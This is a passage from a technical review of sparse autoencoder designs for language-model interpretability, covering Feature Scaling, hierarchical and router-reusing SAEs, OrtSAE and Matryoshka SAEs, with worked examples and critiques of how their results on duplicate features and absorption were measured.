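Xu and colleagues say that amplifying high-frequency components lets the encoder preserve more fine detail, but an ordinary encoder could preserve the same detail by learning longer deviations. So if Feature Scaling lowers the error, the ordinary SAE must have stopped at a worse solution, perhaps because it needed more steps or a different learning rate.

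### How training changes

Write c = 1 + ω, and let G_j be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stretched vector ŵ_j, with average Ḡ over the expert. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the underlying vector w_j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \bar{G} + c\,(G_j-\bar{G})$$

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves w_j by −η times this amount. Feature Scaling then stretches the deviations again when it computes the new ŵ_j. With ω held fixed, the total change is

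$$\Delta\hat{w}_j = -\eta\left[\bar{G} + c^2\,(G_j-\bar{G})\right]$$

The average moves at its normal speed, and the deviations move c² times as fast. If ω = 2, they move nine times as fast.

Multiplying a gradient by c hardly changes Adam's step, so one factor of c mostly cancels. The other factor remains because it comes from stretching the weights after the update. The deviations therefore move roughly c times as fast, much as if the encoder had a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE. The cancellation isn't exact because each weight's gradient combines a contribution from the average with one from the deviation.

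The deviations are also c times as long as they would be with the same underlying weights, so Adam may move them no faster than before relative to their length. Learning ω could still help, because every active feature contributes to its gradient. If all the encoder vectors need to be longer, training can lengthen them together instead of one at a time.

Feature Scaling also gives a gradient to features that are off for every input. Normally these features get none, but here their vectors are part of the average, so feature j gets a gradient of −ωḠ even when G_j is zero.

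Suppose an expert has four features and only the first is active, with a gradient of (−0.4, 0). Without scaling, gradient descent moves the first feature's vector by 0.4η in the first dimension and leaves the other three vectors unchanged. With c = 3, it moves the first vector by 2.8η and each of the others by −0.8η in the same dimension. In an expert with hundreds of features, plain gradient descent would move each inactive feature much less, but Adam could enlarge that shift because it also scales up small gradients.

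The inactive features move in the opposite direction from the active ones. If the active features are learning to respond more strongly to their expert's typical input, the inactive ones will respond less to it. So this gradient isn't a substitute for AuxK and might keep some features dead. Xu and colleagues don't report death rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Which features fire

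A feature's score on an input x has one part from the average vector and one from the deviation:

$$\hat{w}_j\cdot x = \bar{w}\cdot x + (1+\omega)(w_j-\bar{w})\cdot x$$

Within an expert, the first part is the same for every feature, so changing ω while keeping the underlying weights fixed doesn't change how the features rank, as long as 1 + ω is positive. In an SAE with one active expert, TopK would therefore select the same features.

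When several experts are active, rescaling can change which features are selected, because the experts have different averages. The table shows three features from two active experts, A and B, on a made-up input.

| Feature | Part from the average | Part from the deviation | Score at ω = 0 | Score at ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| A2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| B1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

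If k = 2, the SAE selects A1 and A2 at ω = 0. These features score highly mainly because the input matches what all of expert A's features have in common. At ω = 2, the SAE selects B1 and A1, which come from different experts.

This gives some support to the claim by Xu and colleagues that Feature Scaling makes activations more diverse, at least with several active experts. With one active expert, Feature Scaling has no direct effect on which features fire, so any change must come from training. That may be why their results differ between the two cases.

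### Training with and without Feature Scaling

Xu and colleagues trained versions of the Scale SAE with and without Feature Scaling, varying the number of active experts, e, and the number of active features, L0. Error was lower and loss recovered was higher with Feature Scaling in nearly all the settings they tested. These are the changes they give figures for:

| Measure | Setting | Change with Feature Scaling |
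|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | e = 16, average | 10.9% lower |
| Loss recovered | e = 16, average | 1.75% higher |
| Loss recovered | L0 = 2, average | 4.13% higher |
| Features with a near copy | L0 = 16 | More than 50% fewer |
| Activation overlap | Several active experts, average | 6.19% lower |
| Activation overlap | e = 8, L0 = 2 | 25.42% lower |
| Activation overlap | e = 16, L0 = 2 | 31.25% lower |
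| Activation overlap | e = 1 | Higher |

Reconstruction improved most with 16 active experts and very few active features, where the unscaled model did unusually badly. Feature Scaling may therefore be more useful for repairing a poorly trained model than for improving a good one.

Feature Scaling can't explain most of the Scale SAE's advantage in the main comparison, where versions with two, four or eight active experts had 37 to 43% less error than the next-best baseline. Even if Feature Scaling cut their error by the full 10.9%, their error without it would still have been about 30 to 36% below the baseline.

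The results for activation overlap between tokens are less convincing, because duplicate features can lower this overlap too. The largest percentage changes also come from SAEs with only two active features per token. Two tokens can then share none, one or both of their features, and most pairs shared none, so a 31.25% fall could be small in absolute terms.

Xu and colleagues' description of the overlap distribution is also confusing. They say that Feature Scaling shifted the distribution to the right among pairs of verbs that shared any features, and they interpret this as less overlap. But if the horizontal axis is the number of shared features, a shift to the right means more overlap. The average across all pairs could still have fallen if fewer pairs shared any features, but the pairs that did would have shared more of them under Feature Scaling.

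### The split may not matter

Xu and colleagues found that ω always became positive and was larger in models with more active experts. They call this a scaling law and take the positive value as a sign that the model benefits from amplifying fine detail. A simpler possible explanation is that the encoder vectors just needed to be longer.

With 16 active experts, features may have to fire about 16 times as strongly to make up for the router's probability weights, while with two experts, about twice as strongly could be enough. A larger ω makes the features fire more strongly, so we would expect ω to grow with the number of active experts even if separating the average from the deviations had no benefit.

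How close Feature Scaling comes to simply lengthening every vector depends on the length of the average. In an SAE with 24,576 features and 64 experts, each expert has 384 features. If their encoder vectors were random directions of length one, the average would have a length of only about 1/√384, or 0.05. The formula for the stretched vector can also be written as

$$\hat{w}_j = (1+\omega)\,w_j - \omega\,\bar{w}$$

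With ω = 2, this triples a vector of length one and subtracts a vector of length 0.1, so the first vector's direction hardly changes. If an expert's features were similar to each other, the average would be longer and the split would matter more, but Xu and colleagues don't report the average's length.

They did compare three choices for the part that ω leaves unchanged:

- the average of the expert's encoder vectors, as in the standard method;
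- the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere;
- a matrix that the SAE learns during training.

The identity matrix gave a much higher reconstruction error at every sparsity level. The average and the learned matrix performed about equally well, and the differences between them were often no larger than the normal variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues chose the average because it is simpler and has no extra parameters.

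All of this is compatible with the simpler explanation. With the identity matrix, increasing ω lengthens each encoder vector but also subtracts ω from one of its entries. For a vector of length one and ω = 2, that adds an unrelated component of length 2 to a vector of length 3. The weights then have to change to undo the damage. The average may do well because it is short enough to cause little damage, and the learned matrix can change to cause as little as possible.

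The most informative comparison would be to multiply the whole encoder by one learned number, because this would lengthen the vectors without changing their directions. None of the three options does this. Another useful test would be to divide the router probabilities by their total over the active experts, so that they add up to one. If either change fixed the model with 16 active experts, separating the average from the deviations would probably be unnecessary.

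### Fewer near copies, but of which vectors?

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they count near copies among the decoder vectors, the original encoder vectors or the rescaled ones. They refer to the "learned feature dictionary", which usually means the decoder vectors.

If the similarities were computed from decoder vectors, their drop of more than half is good evidence that training found more varied directions. Feature Scaling doesn't directly change the decoder, so the similarities could fall only if the SAE learned different directions.

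If they used the stretched encoder vectors, some of the reduction may be automatic, as in the example where the similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.83. Suppose two encoder vectors have the same length, their deviations are at right angles to the average, and the average accounts for a share q of their squared length. Their similarity then changes from s to s′, where

$$1-s' = \frac{c^2\,(1-s)}{q + c^2\,(1-q)}$$

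The table shows what happens to a pair with an initial similarity of 0.92 when the deviations triple.

| Share of squared length from the average | Similarity after scaling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.60 |

Stretching has almost no effect on this pair if the average is short, but it moves the pair below the threshold if the average accounts for half of the squared length. Xu and colleagues found high similarity within experts, so the average could be long enough for stretching to matter.

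Stretching doesn't always reduce similarity. Suppose an expert has the encoder vectors (1, 1), (1, 4) and (1, −5), whose average is (1, 0). The first two have a similarity of 0.86. Tripling their deviations from the average turns them into (1, 3) and (1, 12), which raises their similarity to 0.97 and makes them count as near copies when they didn't before. Exact copies remain identical for any ω because they have the same deviation.

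Even without scaling, encoder vectors are a poor guide to duplication. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares SAEs by their decoder vectors, as Neel Nanda had proposed, because training also adjusts encoder vectors to reduce interference. Counting near copies among the decoder vectors of live features in the SAEs that Xu and colleagues already trained would show whether Feature Scaling reduced duplication.

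## Can the experts come from a hierarchy or from the model itself?

The Switch SAE and the Scale SAE both train a separate router to choose experts, but two other designs do not. In the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), each feature of an ordinary TopK SAE has its own expert, which runs whenever that feature fires. NR-SAE works only on language models that are themselves mixtures of experts, and it reuses the routing decisions of the model's own router.

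Both designs beat the baselines in their original papers. But the H-SAE had more active features than its baseline, and it lost its advantage in a later test at equal width and sparsity. Neither paper counts near-duplicate features, so the evidence on duplication is mostly indirect.

### A feature that opens an expert

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced the H-SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They built on earlier evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the sum of a direction for dogs in general and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing vectors for all the breeds lie in a subspace with only a few dimensions.

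The H-SAE has the same structure. With K for the set of active top-level features,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\in K}\Big(z_j\,d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x\big)\Big)$$

1. Score all the top-level features and keep the k largest, as in a TopK SAE.
2. For each active feature j, multiply the activation by a learned matrix Π_j^down, which reduces it to a few dimensions.
3. Run the small SAE that belongs to feature j on this short vector, and keep only its strongest subfeature.
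4. Use a second learned matrix, Π_j^up, to turn the result back into a full-length vector.
5. Add up the contributions of the top-level features and the subfeatures.

Suppose a top-level feature for dogs uses (1, 0, 0) as both its encoder and decoder vector, and its expert works on the other two dimensions. The expert has subfeatures for corgis (1, 0), greyhounds (−0.5, 0.87) and shih tzus (−0.5, −0.87). If the activation is (3, 1, 0.2), the dog feature contributes (3, 0, 0) and the expert receives (1, 0.2). Only the corgi subfeature has a positive score, so the expert contributes (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.04.

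This design avoids one cause of duplication in the Switch SAE. Every input can use every top-level feature, so a common concept such as quotation marks needs only one of them and no copies in the experts.

The experts also add little computation. One version has 16,384 top-level features with 16 subfeatures each, for about 279,000 features in all. On Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, scoring the top-level features takes about 38 million multiplications per token. Projecting into and back out of 32 experts' four-dimensional subspaces adds about 0.6 million.

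### Making the top level useful

An H-SAE trained only on the final reconstruction could use its top-level features just to switch experts on. In the example, if the expert's subspace also included the first dimension, the corgi subfeature could add all of (3, 1, 0) to the reconstruction and the dog feature could add nothing. The error would still be 0.04, but the dog feature would no longer represent dogs.

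Muchane and colleagues therefore add a second reconstruction term for the top level alone, with β = 0.1:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,\Big\|x-\sum_{j\in K} z_j d_j\Big\|^2$$

When the dog feature writes (3, 0, 0), the top level alone has an error of 1.04, and the total loss is 0.04 + 0.104 = 0.144. When it writes nothing, the top-level error is 10.04 and the total loss is 1.044. So training favours a dog feature that contributes as much as possible.

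They also add a small L1 penalty and a penalty on overlap between the encoder vector of one top-level feature and the decoder vectors of the others. With m top-level features,

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

If w_i · d_j is zero, feature j's output has no effect on feature i's score. Two copies of a feature with matching encoder and decoder vectors would make this product large, so the penalty discourages them. Muchane and colleagues hoped the penalty would prevent redundant features, such as several for dogs, but weren't sure how to measure whether it did.

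They found that the penalty did reduce dead features. With either the penalty or AuxK, well under 1% of features were dead. They counted dead features over 300 batches, which they call roughly a million tokens, although 300 batches of 32,512 vectors are nearly 10 million. The penalty can therefore replace AuxK, but there is no sign that it works better.

Muchane and colleagues don't explain why the penalty helps. It may help by giving every feature a gradient, including features that never fire. Some features may never fire because their encoder vectors point away from the mean activation, which keeps their scores below zero. The mean is roughly a weighted sum of decoder vectors, so as the penalty brings an encoder vector's overlaps with them closer to zero, the feature's score rises towards zero. These SAEs could well have such features, since they neither subtract the mean nor use offsets.

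But the penalty as printed looks too weak for this. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it comes to about 0.0000013, and the loss multiplies it by 0.1. The reconstruction error, on activations of length one, is probably about a million times larger. The code may scale the penalty differently from the formula.

### Better reconstruction, but with more active features

Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages, and made four passes over them. Their baseline was a TopK SAE with AuxK, which reconstructed about as well as the SAEs Google published for the model. At every width they tried, the H-SAE explained more variance and damaged the model's predictions less than a TopK SAE with as many features as the H-SAE's top level. An H-SAE with 64 subfeatures per expert roughly matched a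 standard SAE that needed four times the computation.

However, both kinds of SAE had k = 32, and the H-SAE also activates one subfeature for each of its 32 open experts, so it could use up to 64 features per input against the baseline's 32. An H-SAE with four-dimensional subspaces also has about five times as many weights as a TopK SAE with the same top-level width, and one with the eight-dimensional subspaces used with 64 subfeatures has about nine times as many. So the results show that the H-SAE makes good use of computation, but not that a hierarchy is better than a flat dictionary with the same number of active features.

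*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares an H-SAE and a TopK SAE more evenly, using activations from three vision models. The H-SAE had 361 experts with 16 subfeatures each, for a total of 6,137 features, and the TopK SAE had 6,144. Both used 64 active features per input.

| Activations | Variance unexplained, TopK | Variance unexplained, H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
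| CLIP | 11.04% | 11.45% |
| DINOv2 | 20.29% | 26.47% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, image patches | 19.20% | 21.68% |

The H-SAE was worse on all three, although by a rough count it needed less than a quarter of the computation on the first two. The test may also have put it at a disadvantage. With 32 of 361 top-level features active, each fires on about 9% of inputs on average, compared with 0.2% in an H-SAE with 16,384 top-level features. Features that fire so often have to be very broad, and broad features may not divide neatly into subtypes.

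### Are the features more distinct?

Muchane and colleagues tested for one kind of redundancy, where an SAE has separate features for the same thing in different languages, such as French and English full stops. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. On average, English and French shared 3.8 of the eight features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. For English and German the figures were 3.3 and 2.5, and for French and Spanish 5.1 and 4.4.

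The gain is consistent across all six language pairs, but it may not mean the H-SAE has fewer copies. If the eight features came only from the top level, the differences between languages could have moved to the subfeatures, where this test would miss them. Counting near copies at both levels would be a more direct test.

The H-SAE also showed less feature absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might not fire on "London" if London has its own feature. Absorption increased more slowly with width in the H-SAE than in the standard SAE.

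The evidence on interpretability is mostly examples. One top-level feature fires on marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and has subfeatures for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another covers airports, with a subfeature for their size. Muchane and colleagues chose not to run general automated interpretability tests, which they consider misleading for abstract features.

In the image models, the hierarchy looked much worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* measures a feature's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it. Subfeatures should be more specific than their parents, but in the H-SAE they almost never were, and the paper concludes that the hierarchy "lacks semantic meaning". A standard TopK SAE did better on this measure when the researchers inferred parents and children from which features fired together.

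### The cost of having one parent

A subfeature can fire only when its parent does, which can create dead features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) imposed the same rule on SAEs for GPT-2 small. In a four-level version, 8% of the features on the third level were dead despite an auxiliary loss like AuxK. Periodically moving dead features to parents that were active and had large errors reduced that share to almost zero, but Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead features as a limitation. The H-SAE never moves its subfeatures, and Muchane and colleagues don't report a separate death rate for them.

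Some concepts also have more than one parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B that lets each feature have any number of parents, including none. About 65% of its features had neither parents nor children. Of the features with a parent, 24% had more than one. A feature for appellants in lawsuits had three parents, one that fired on appeal courts, one on forms of the word "appeal" and one on the parties to a case.

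In an H-SAE, all three parents' experts could learn the same appellant subfeature. The copies wouldn't compete for a place, since each open expert has its own place for one subfeature, although the SAE would reconstruct better if the experts used those places for different things. The 24% depends on the thresholds and training method that Shen and colleagues used, so it's only a rough guide to how often this might happen. The H-SAE also requires every subfeature to have a parent, while the similarly named HSAE of Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, leaves 20% of features unassigned. (HSAE trains several complete SAEs and links their features, so it doesn't save computation.)

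### Reusing the model's router

NR-SAE takes its experts from the language model. Bistras and Johnson trained it on the 15th of 30 layers in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to eight of 128 experts. Each expert has its own bank of 512 features. When the model runs an expert on a token, NR-SAE uses that expert's bank to reconstruct the expert's output with at most four features. Eight banks are used per token, so NR-SAE scores 4,096 of its 65,536 features and uses up to 32. The model's router stays frozen.

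A second version is a transcoder, which predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. All eight banks then receive the same input, and each predicts its own expert's output.

An advantage over an arbitrary baseline could have several causes, such as more features in total or simply the division into banks. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three controls:

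- **Wide rank banks** have as many features and weights as NR-SAE but ignore which expert ran. The first bank handles the output of the router's first choice, whichever expert that is, the second bank handles its second choice, and so on. This tests whether NR-SAE's total size explains its results.
- **Narrow rank banks** work the same way but have 512 features each, so they score as many features per token as NR-SAE. This tests whether the number of available features explains the results.
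- **Shuffled banks** have exactly NR-SAE's structure, but the matching of experts to banks changes at random with every passage. This tests whether any division into 128 banks would do.

The table shows the share of variance that each explained in the experts' outputs, weighted by how much the router relied on each expert.

| Design | Banks × features | Features scored per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
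|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled banks | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE performed best on both tasks, and its worst run beat the best run of every control. Knowing which expert ran is therefore useful, at least early in training. Each design was trained on only 10 million tokens, about 1% of what Mudide and colleagues used for their main Switch SAEs.

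The wide banks may have needed much more training. They did worse than the narrow banks in the prediction task, although they could represent anything the narrow banks could by leaving the extra features unused. Dead features might be part of the reason, since each feature in a wide bank competes with 8,191 others for four places. Bistras and Johnson used no revival loss and don't report death rates. NR-SAE's lead over the wide banks in reconstruction didn't shrink between 2 million and 10 million tokens, but the run was too short to tell whether the lead would last.

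The shuffled banks were also at a disadvantage because each had to learn features for all 128 experts from about 625,000 expert outputs on average. A narrow rank bank also had to cover all 128 experts, but it had 10 million outputs to learn from. In the prediction task, a shuffled bank also had no information about which expert it was supposed to predict, so its score of 0.118 is a poor measure of how good its features were.

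### What comes from the subspace?

Some of NR-SAE's advantage may come from the size of the model's experts. Each expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B computes 704 hidden values and multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce a 2,816-dimensional output. An expert's outputs therefore all lie in a subspace with at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the full space. A bank that serves one expert can put all its features in that subspace. A rank bank has to cover the subspaces of all the experts. If these subspaces were unrelated, a direction learned for one expert would have only about a quarter of its squared length in another expert's subspace.

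Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the gain this explains. They suggest comparing NR-SAE with the four largest contributions from each expert's own 704 hidden values, a baseline that would need no training. They haven't tried a learned router over the same 128 banks, which would show whether the model's choices are better than learned ones or only take less compute to obtain. They also haven't compared NR-SAE with an ordinary SAE trained on the layer's combined output.

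They didn't count duplicates across banks either, although they acknowledge the redundancy that Xu and colleagues describe in SAEs made of experts. The usual count could miss such duplicates in NR-SAE. If two experts wrote to random 704-dimensional subspaces, the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other could hardly exceed 0.87, so no pair of features from different banks would reach the threshold of 0.9, even if both represented the same concept. Real experts' subspaces may overlap more, but it would be safer to also compare when the features fire.

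Bistras and Johnson also didn't test whether people can interpret the features, or how well the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its experts' outputs. NR-SAE scores a sixteenth as many features as the wide rank banks, but training took 10 to 12% longer for reconstruction and 10 to 16% longer for prediction. They suspect the slowdown comes partly from the overhead of sending data to many small banks, but haven't profiled the code.

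## Does penalising similar directions give more distinct features?

The most direct way to discourage similar features is to add their similarity to the training loss. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in September 2025, does this for decoder vectors. (The H-SAE's penalty compares encoder vectors with decoder vectors.) OrtSAE makes the decoder vectors almost as dissimilar as random directions and roughly halves feature absorption, while reducing reconstruction accuracy only slightly. There is weaker evidence that the resulting features are more useful.

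### Absorption and composition

In feature absorption, as in the earlier "London" example, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose feature for words starting with S didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder vector included a component for starting with S. Without that component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

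The same fault appeared in a toy model with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, just as the word "short" always starts with S, the feature for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The feature for the specific concept then added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction.

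Feature composition occurs when an SAE merges two independent concepts into one feature. For example, it might learn a feature for red squares even though the model represents "red" and "square" separately.

Sparsity encourages both faults. Suppose the direction for "red" is (1, 0) and the direction for "square" is (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). Two separate features would each fire with strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single "red square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) would give the same reconstruction by firing with strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the single feature would take up one of the k places instead of two.

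The merged feature is similar to both of the others:

| Feature | Decoder vector | Similarity to "red" | Similarity to "square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Square | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Red square | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Absorption has the same geometry. If (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for "short", the absorbing feature's direction is (0.71, 0.71), which has a similarity of 0.71 to the general "starts with S" feature. None of these pairs would count as near copies at the usual threshold of 0.9, but the features in each pair still represent overlapping information.

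### How OrtSAE works

OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with AuxK and one extra loss. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, each training step computes the extra loss as follows:

1. Divide the features at random into eight chunks of 8,192.
2. For each feature, find the largest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any other in the same chunk.
3. Square this similarity, so that the most similar pairs count most.
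4. Average the squares within each chunk, then across the chunks.

With K chunks C_1, …, C_K, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

The total loss includes this term multiplied by 0.25. If the three features in the table formed one chunk, the largest similarity for each would be 0.71, and the penalty would be 0.5. Without the "red square" feature, the penalty would be zero.

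Comparing features only within chunks keeps the computation manageable. Comparing all 65,536 features with each other requires about 4.3 billion similarities, while comparing them within eight chunks of 8,192 requires about 540 million. Doubling the width doubles the number of chunks and therefore the computation, whereas a full comparison would require four times as much. Any two features share a chunk in only about one step in eight, but over about 244,000 training steps this gives roughly 30,000 comparisons.

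The penalty's effectiveness depends on how similar the two vectors are. If θ is the angle between them, the slope of cos²θ is −sin 2θ, which is steepest at 45°, the angle in the "red square" example. The slope is only 28% as steep for a pair with a similarity of 0.99, and it is zero for exact copies. The penalty is therefore better suited to separating partly overlapping features than exact duplicates.

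### Results against BatchTopK

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and L0 values from 25 to 130. The average nearest-neighbour similarity was 2.7 times lower in OrtSAE than in a BatchTopK SAE. At an L0 of 70, they report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition and 9% more distinct features. Explained variance was slightly lower than with BatchTopK, and the language model's loss was almost the same (2.532 compared with 2.531).

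They also trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B, again at an L0 of 70. The table includes Matryoshka SAEs, a competing design. Each cell gives the number for Gemma first, then the number for Llama.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.354 / 0.327 | 0.148 / 0.149 | 0.112 / 0.107 |
| Composition | 0.490 / 0.461 | 0.349 / 0.323 | 0.340 / 0.316 |
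| Absorption | 0.220 / 0.148 | 0.015 / 0.022 | 0.095 / 0.070 |
| Explained variance | 84.3% / 76.9% | 81.1% / 72.2% | 83.6% / 76.2% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.308 / 0.103 | 0.385 / 0.191 | 0.322 / 0.151 |

Absorption fell by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama, so the effect isn't limited to one layer or model. The 65% figure for layer 12 is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues give the reduction there as 0.17, which implies a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09. But in their appendix, where they vary the number of chunks at the same layer and L0, they report absorption rates between 0.15 and 0.20. From 0.26, that would be a reduction of about 40% at best.

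The fastest version took only 4% longer to train than BatchTopK, but it computed the penalty at every fifth step and used 64 small chunks, which led to higher similarity and more absorption. With eight chunks and the penalty still computed at every fifth step, training took 11% longer than BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer in the same test.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs have the same aim but no similarity penalty. In Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary is a series of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. The smallest contains the first 2,048 features, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the input without help from the later features, and the loss adds up their errors:

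$$L = \sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, M is the set of dictionary sizes, and L_aux is AuxK.

To see why this reduces absorption, suppose the small dictionary has a feature for starting with S, and only the full dictionary also has a feature for "short". The activation for "short" is (1, 1). If the S feature stays off and the "short" feature contributes (1, 1), the full dictionary has no error, but the small one has an error of 2. If the S feature contributes (1, 0) and the "short" feature adds (0, 1), the full dictionary still has no error, and the small one's error falls to 1. Training therefore favours an S feature that fires on every word starting with S.

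At an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one feature per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAEs needed three. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%). They also took about 50% longer to train, more than the 15% that Korznikov and colleagues measured.

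Average nearest-neighbour similarity was also much lower in the Matryoshka SAE than in BatchTopK SAEs. OrtSAE lowered it further, by a factor of 1.5 on layer 12, but low similarity is more informative for the Matryoshka SAE because its loss, unlike OrtSAE's, doesn't penalise similarity.

### What feature hedging costs

A small dictionary creates a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has too few features to represent a concept separately, it can reduce its error by mixing a little of that concept into a related feature.

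Suppose four out of five words starting with S have the activation (1, 0) and the fifth, "short", has (1, 1). If a dictionary has a single feature that reconstructs all five as (1, h), its average squared error is 0.8h² + 0.2(1 − h)². The correct direction for "starts with S" has h = 0, which gives an error of 0.2. The error is lower, at 0.16, when h = 0.2, so training moves the feature towards a direction that adds a bit of "short" to every S word.

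Absorption results from sparsity and gets worse in wider SAEs, whereas hedging results from the reconstruction loss and gets worse in narrower ones. Any correlation between concepts can be enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one may include a negative amount of the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones learned, their decoder vectors should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old vectors moved along the new directions, beyond what they would expect for random directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even those with 65,536 features had some. The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs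 is within the range where hedging was worse.

The two faults have opposite effects, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. With five nested dictionaries, each weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, the SAEs were better at detecting concepts from a few features than either standard or ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. They also did better on a test of how well switching off features changes one concept while leaving others unchanged. Larger weights on the small dictionaries worked better on a similar test, spurious correlation removal, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

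Korznikov and colleagues say that OrtSAE avoids hedging because it has no small inner dictionaries, but they didn't measure hedging. Their penalty couldn't detect it either. When a feature includes part of a concept missing from the dictionary, there is no feature for that concept to compare it with.

### Which results are independent of the penalty?

OrtSAE's training penalises similarity between features, so its low nearest-neighbour similarity shows that the optimiser worked, but not that the features are better. Several of the other measures also depend only on the decoder vectors, so they are partly circular.

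Korznikov and colleagues found that 9% of OrtSAE features had a similarity below 0.2 to every feature in the BatchTopK SAE. The corresponding figure for BatchTopK was 1.5%. The 9% is the share of features without a match, rather than an increase in the number of distinct concepts. These features may be new discoveries, but a meaningless direction would also fall below the 0.2 threshold. Among 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.09.

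The composition score has a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues train a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder vectors, using about four features for each vector. If it succeeds, they infer that the original features consist of simpler parts. But vectors that point in unrelated directions are hard to compress whether or not they mean anything. The second SAE has a quarter as many features as the first, so it could explain about 25% of the variance just by copying a quarter of the vectors. OrtSAE's score of 0.34 on Gemma is not far above that. Bussmann and colleagues, as well as Cao and colleagues, measure composition by average nearest-neighbour similarity, which would favour OrtSAE even more directly.

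Absorption is better evidence because it depends on which features fire. Spurious correlation removal, the test with profession and gender described earlier, is also independent of the penalty. OrtSAE improved on BatchTopK in both, though Matryoshka SAEs did better still. OrtSAE was about equal to BatchTopK on automated interpretability, concept detection, and a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others.

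Equal scores on these last tests are weak evidence that the features are right. In a later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with encoder or decoder vectors held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on concept detection, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A dictionary of random directions is nearly orthogonal from the start, so an SAE can have very dissimilar features and good benchmark scores without learning its directions from the data.

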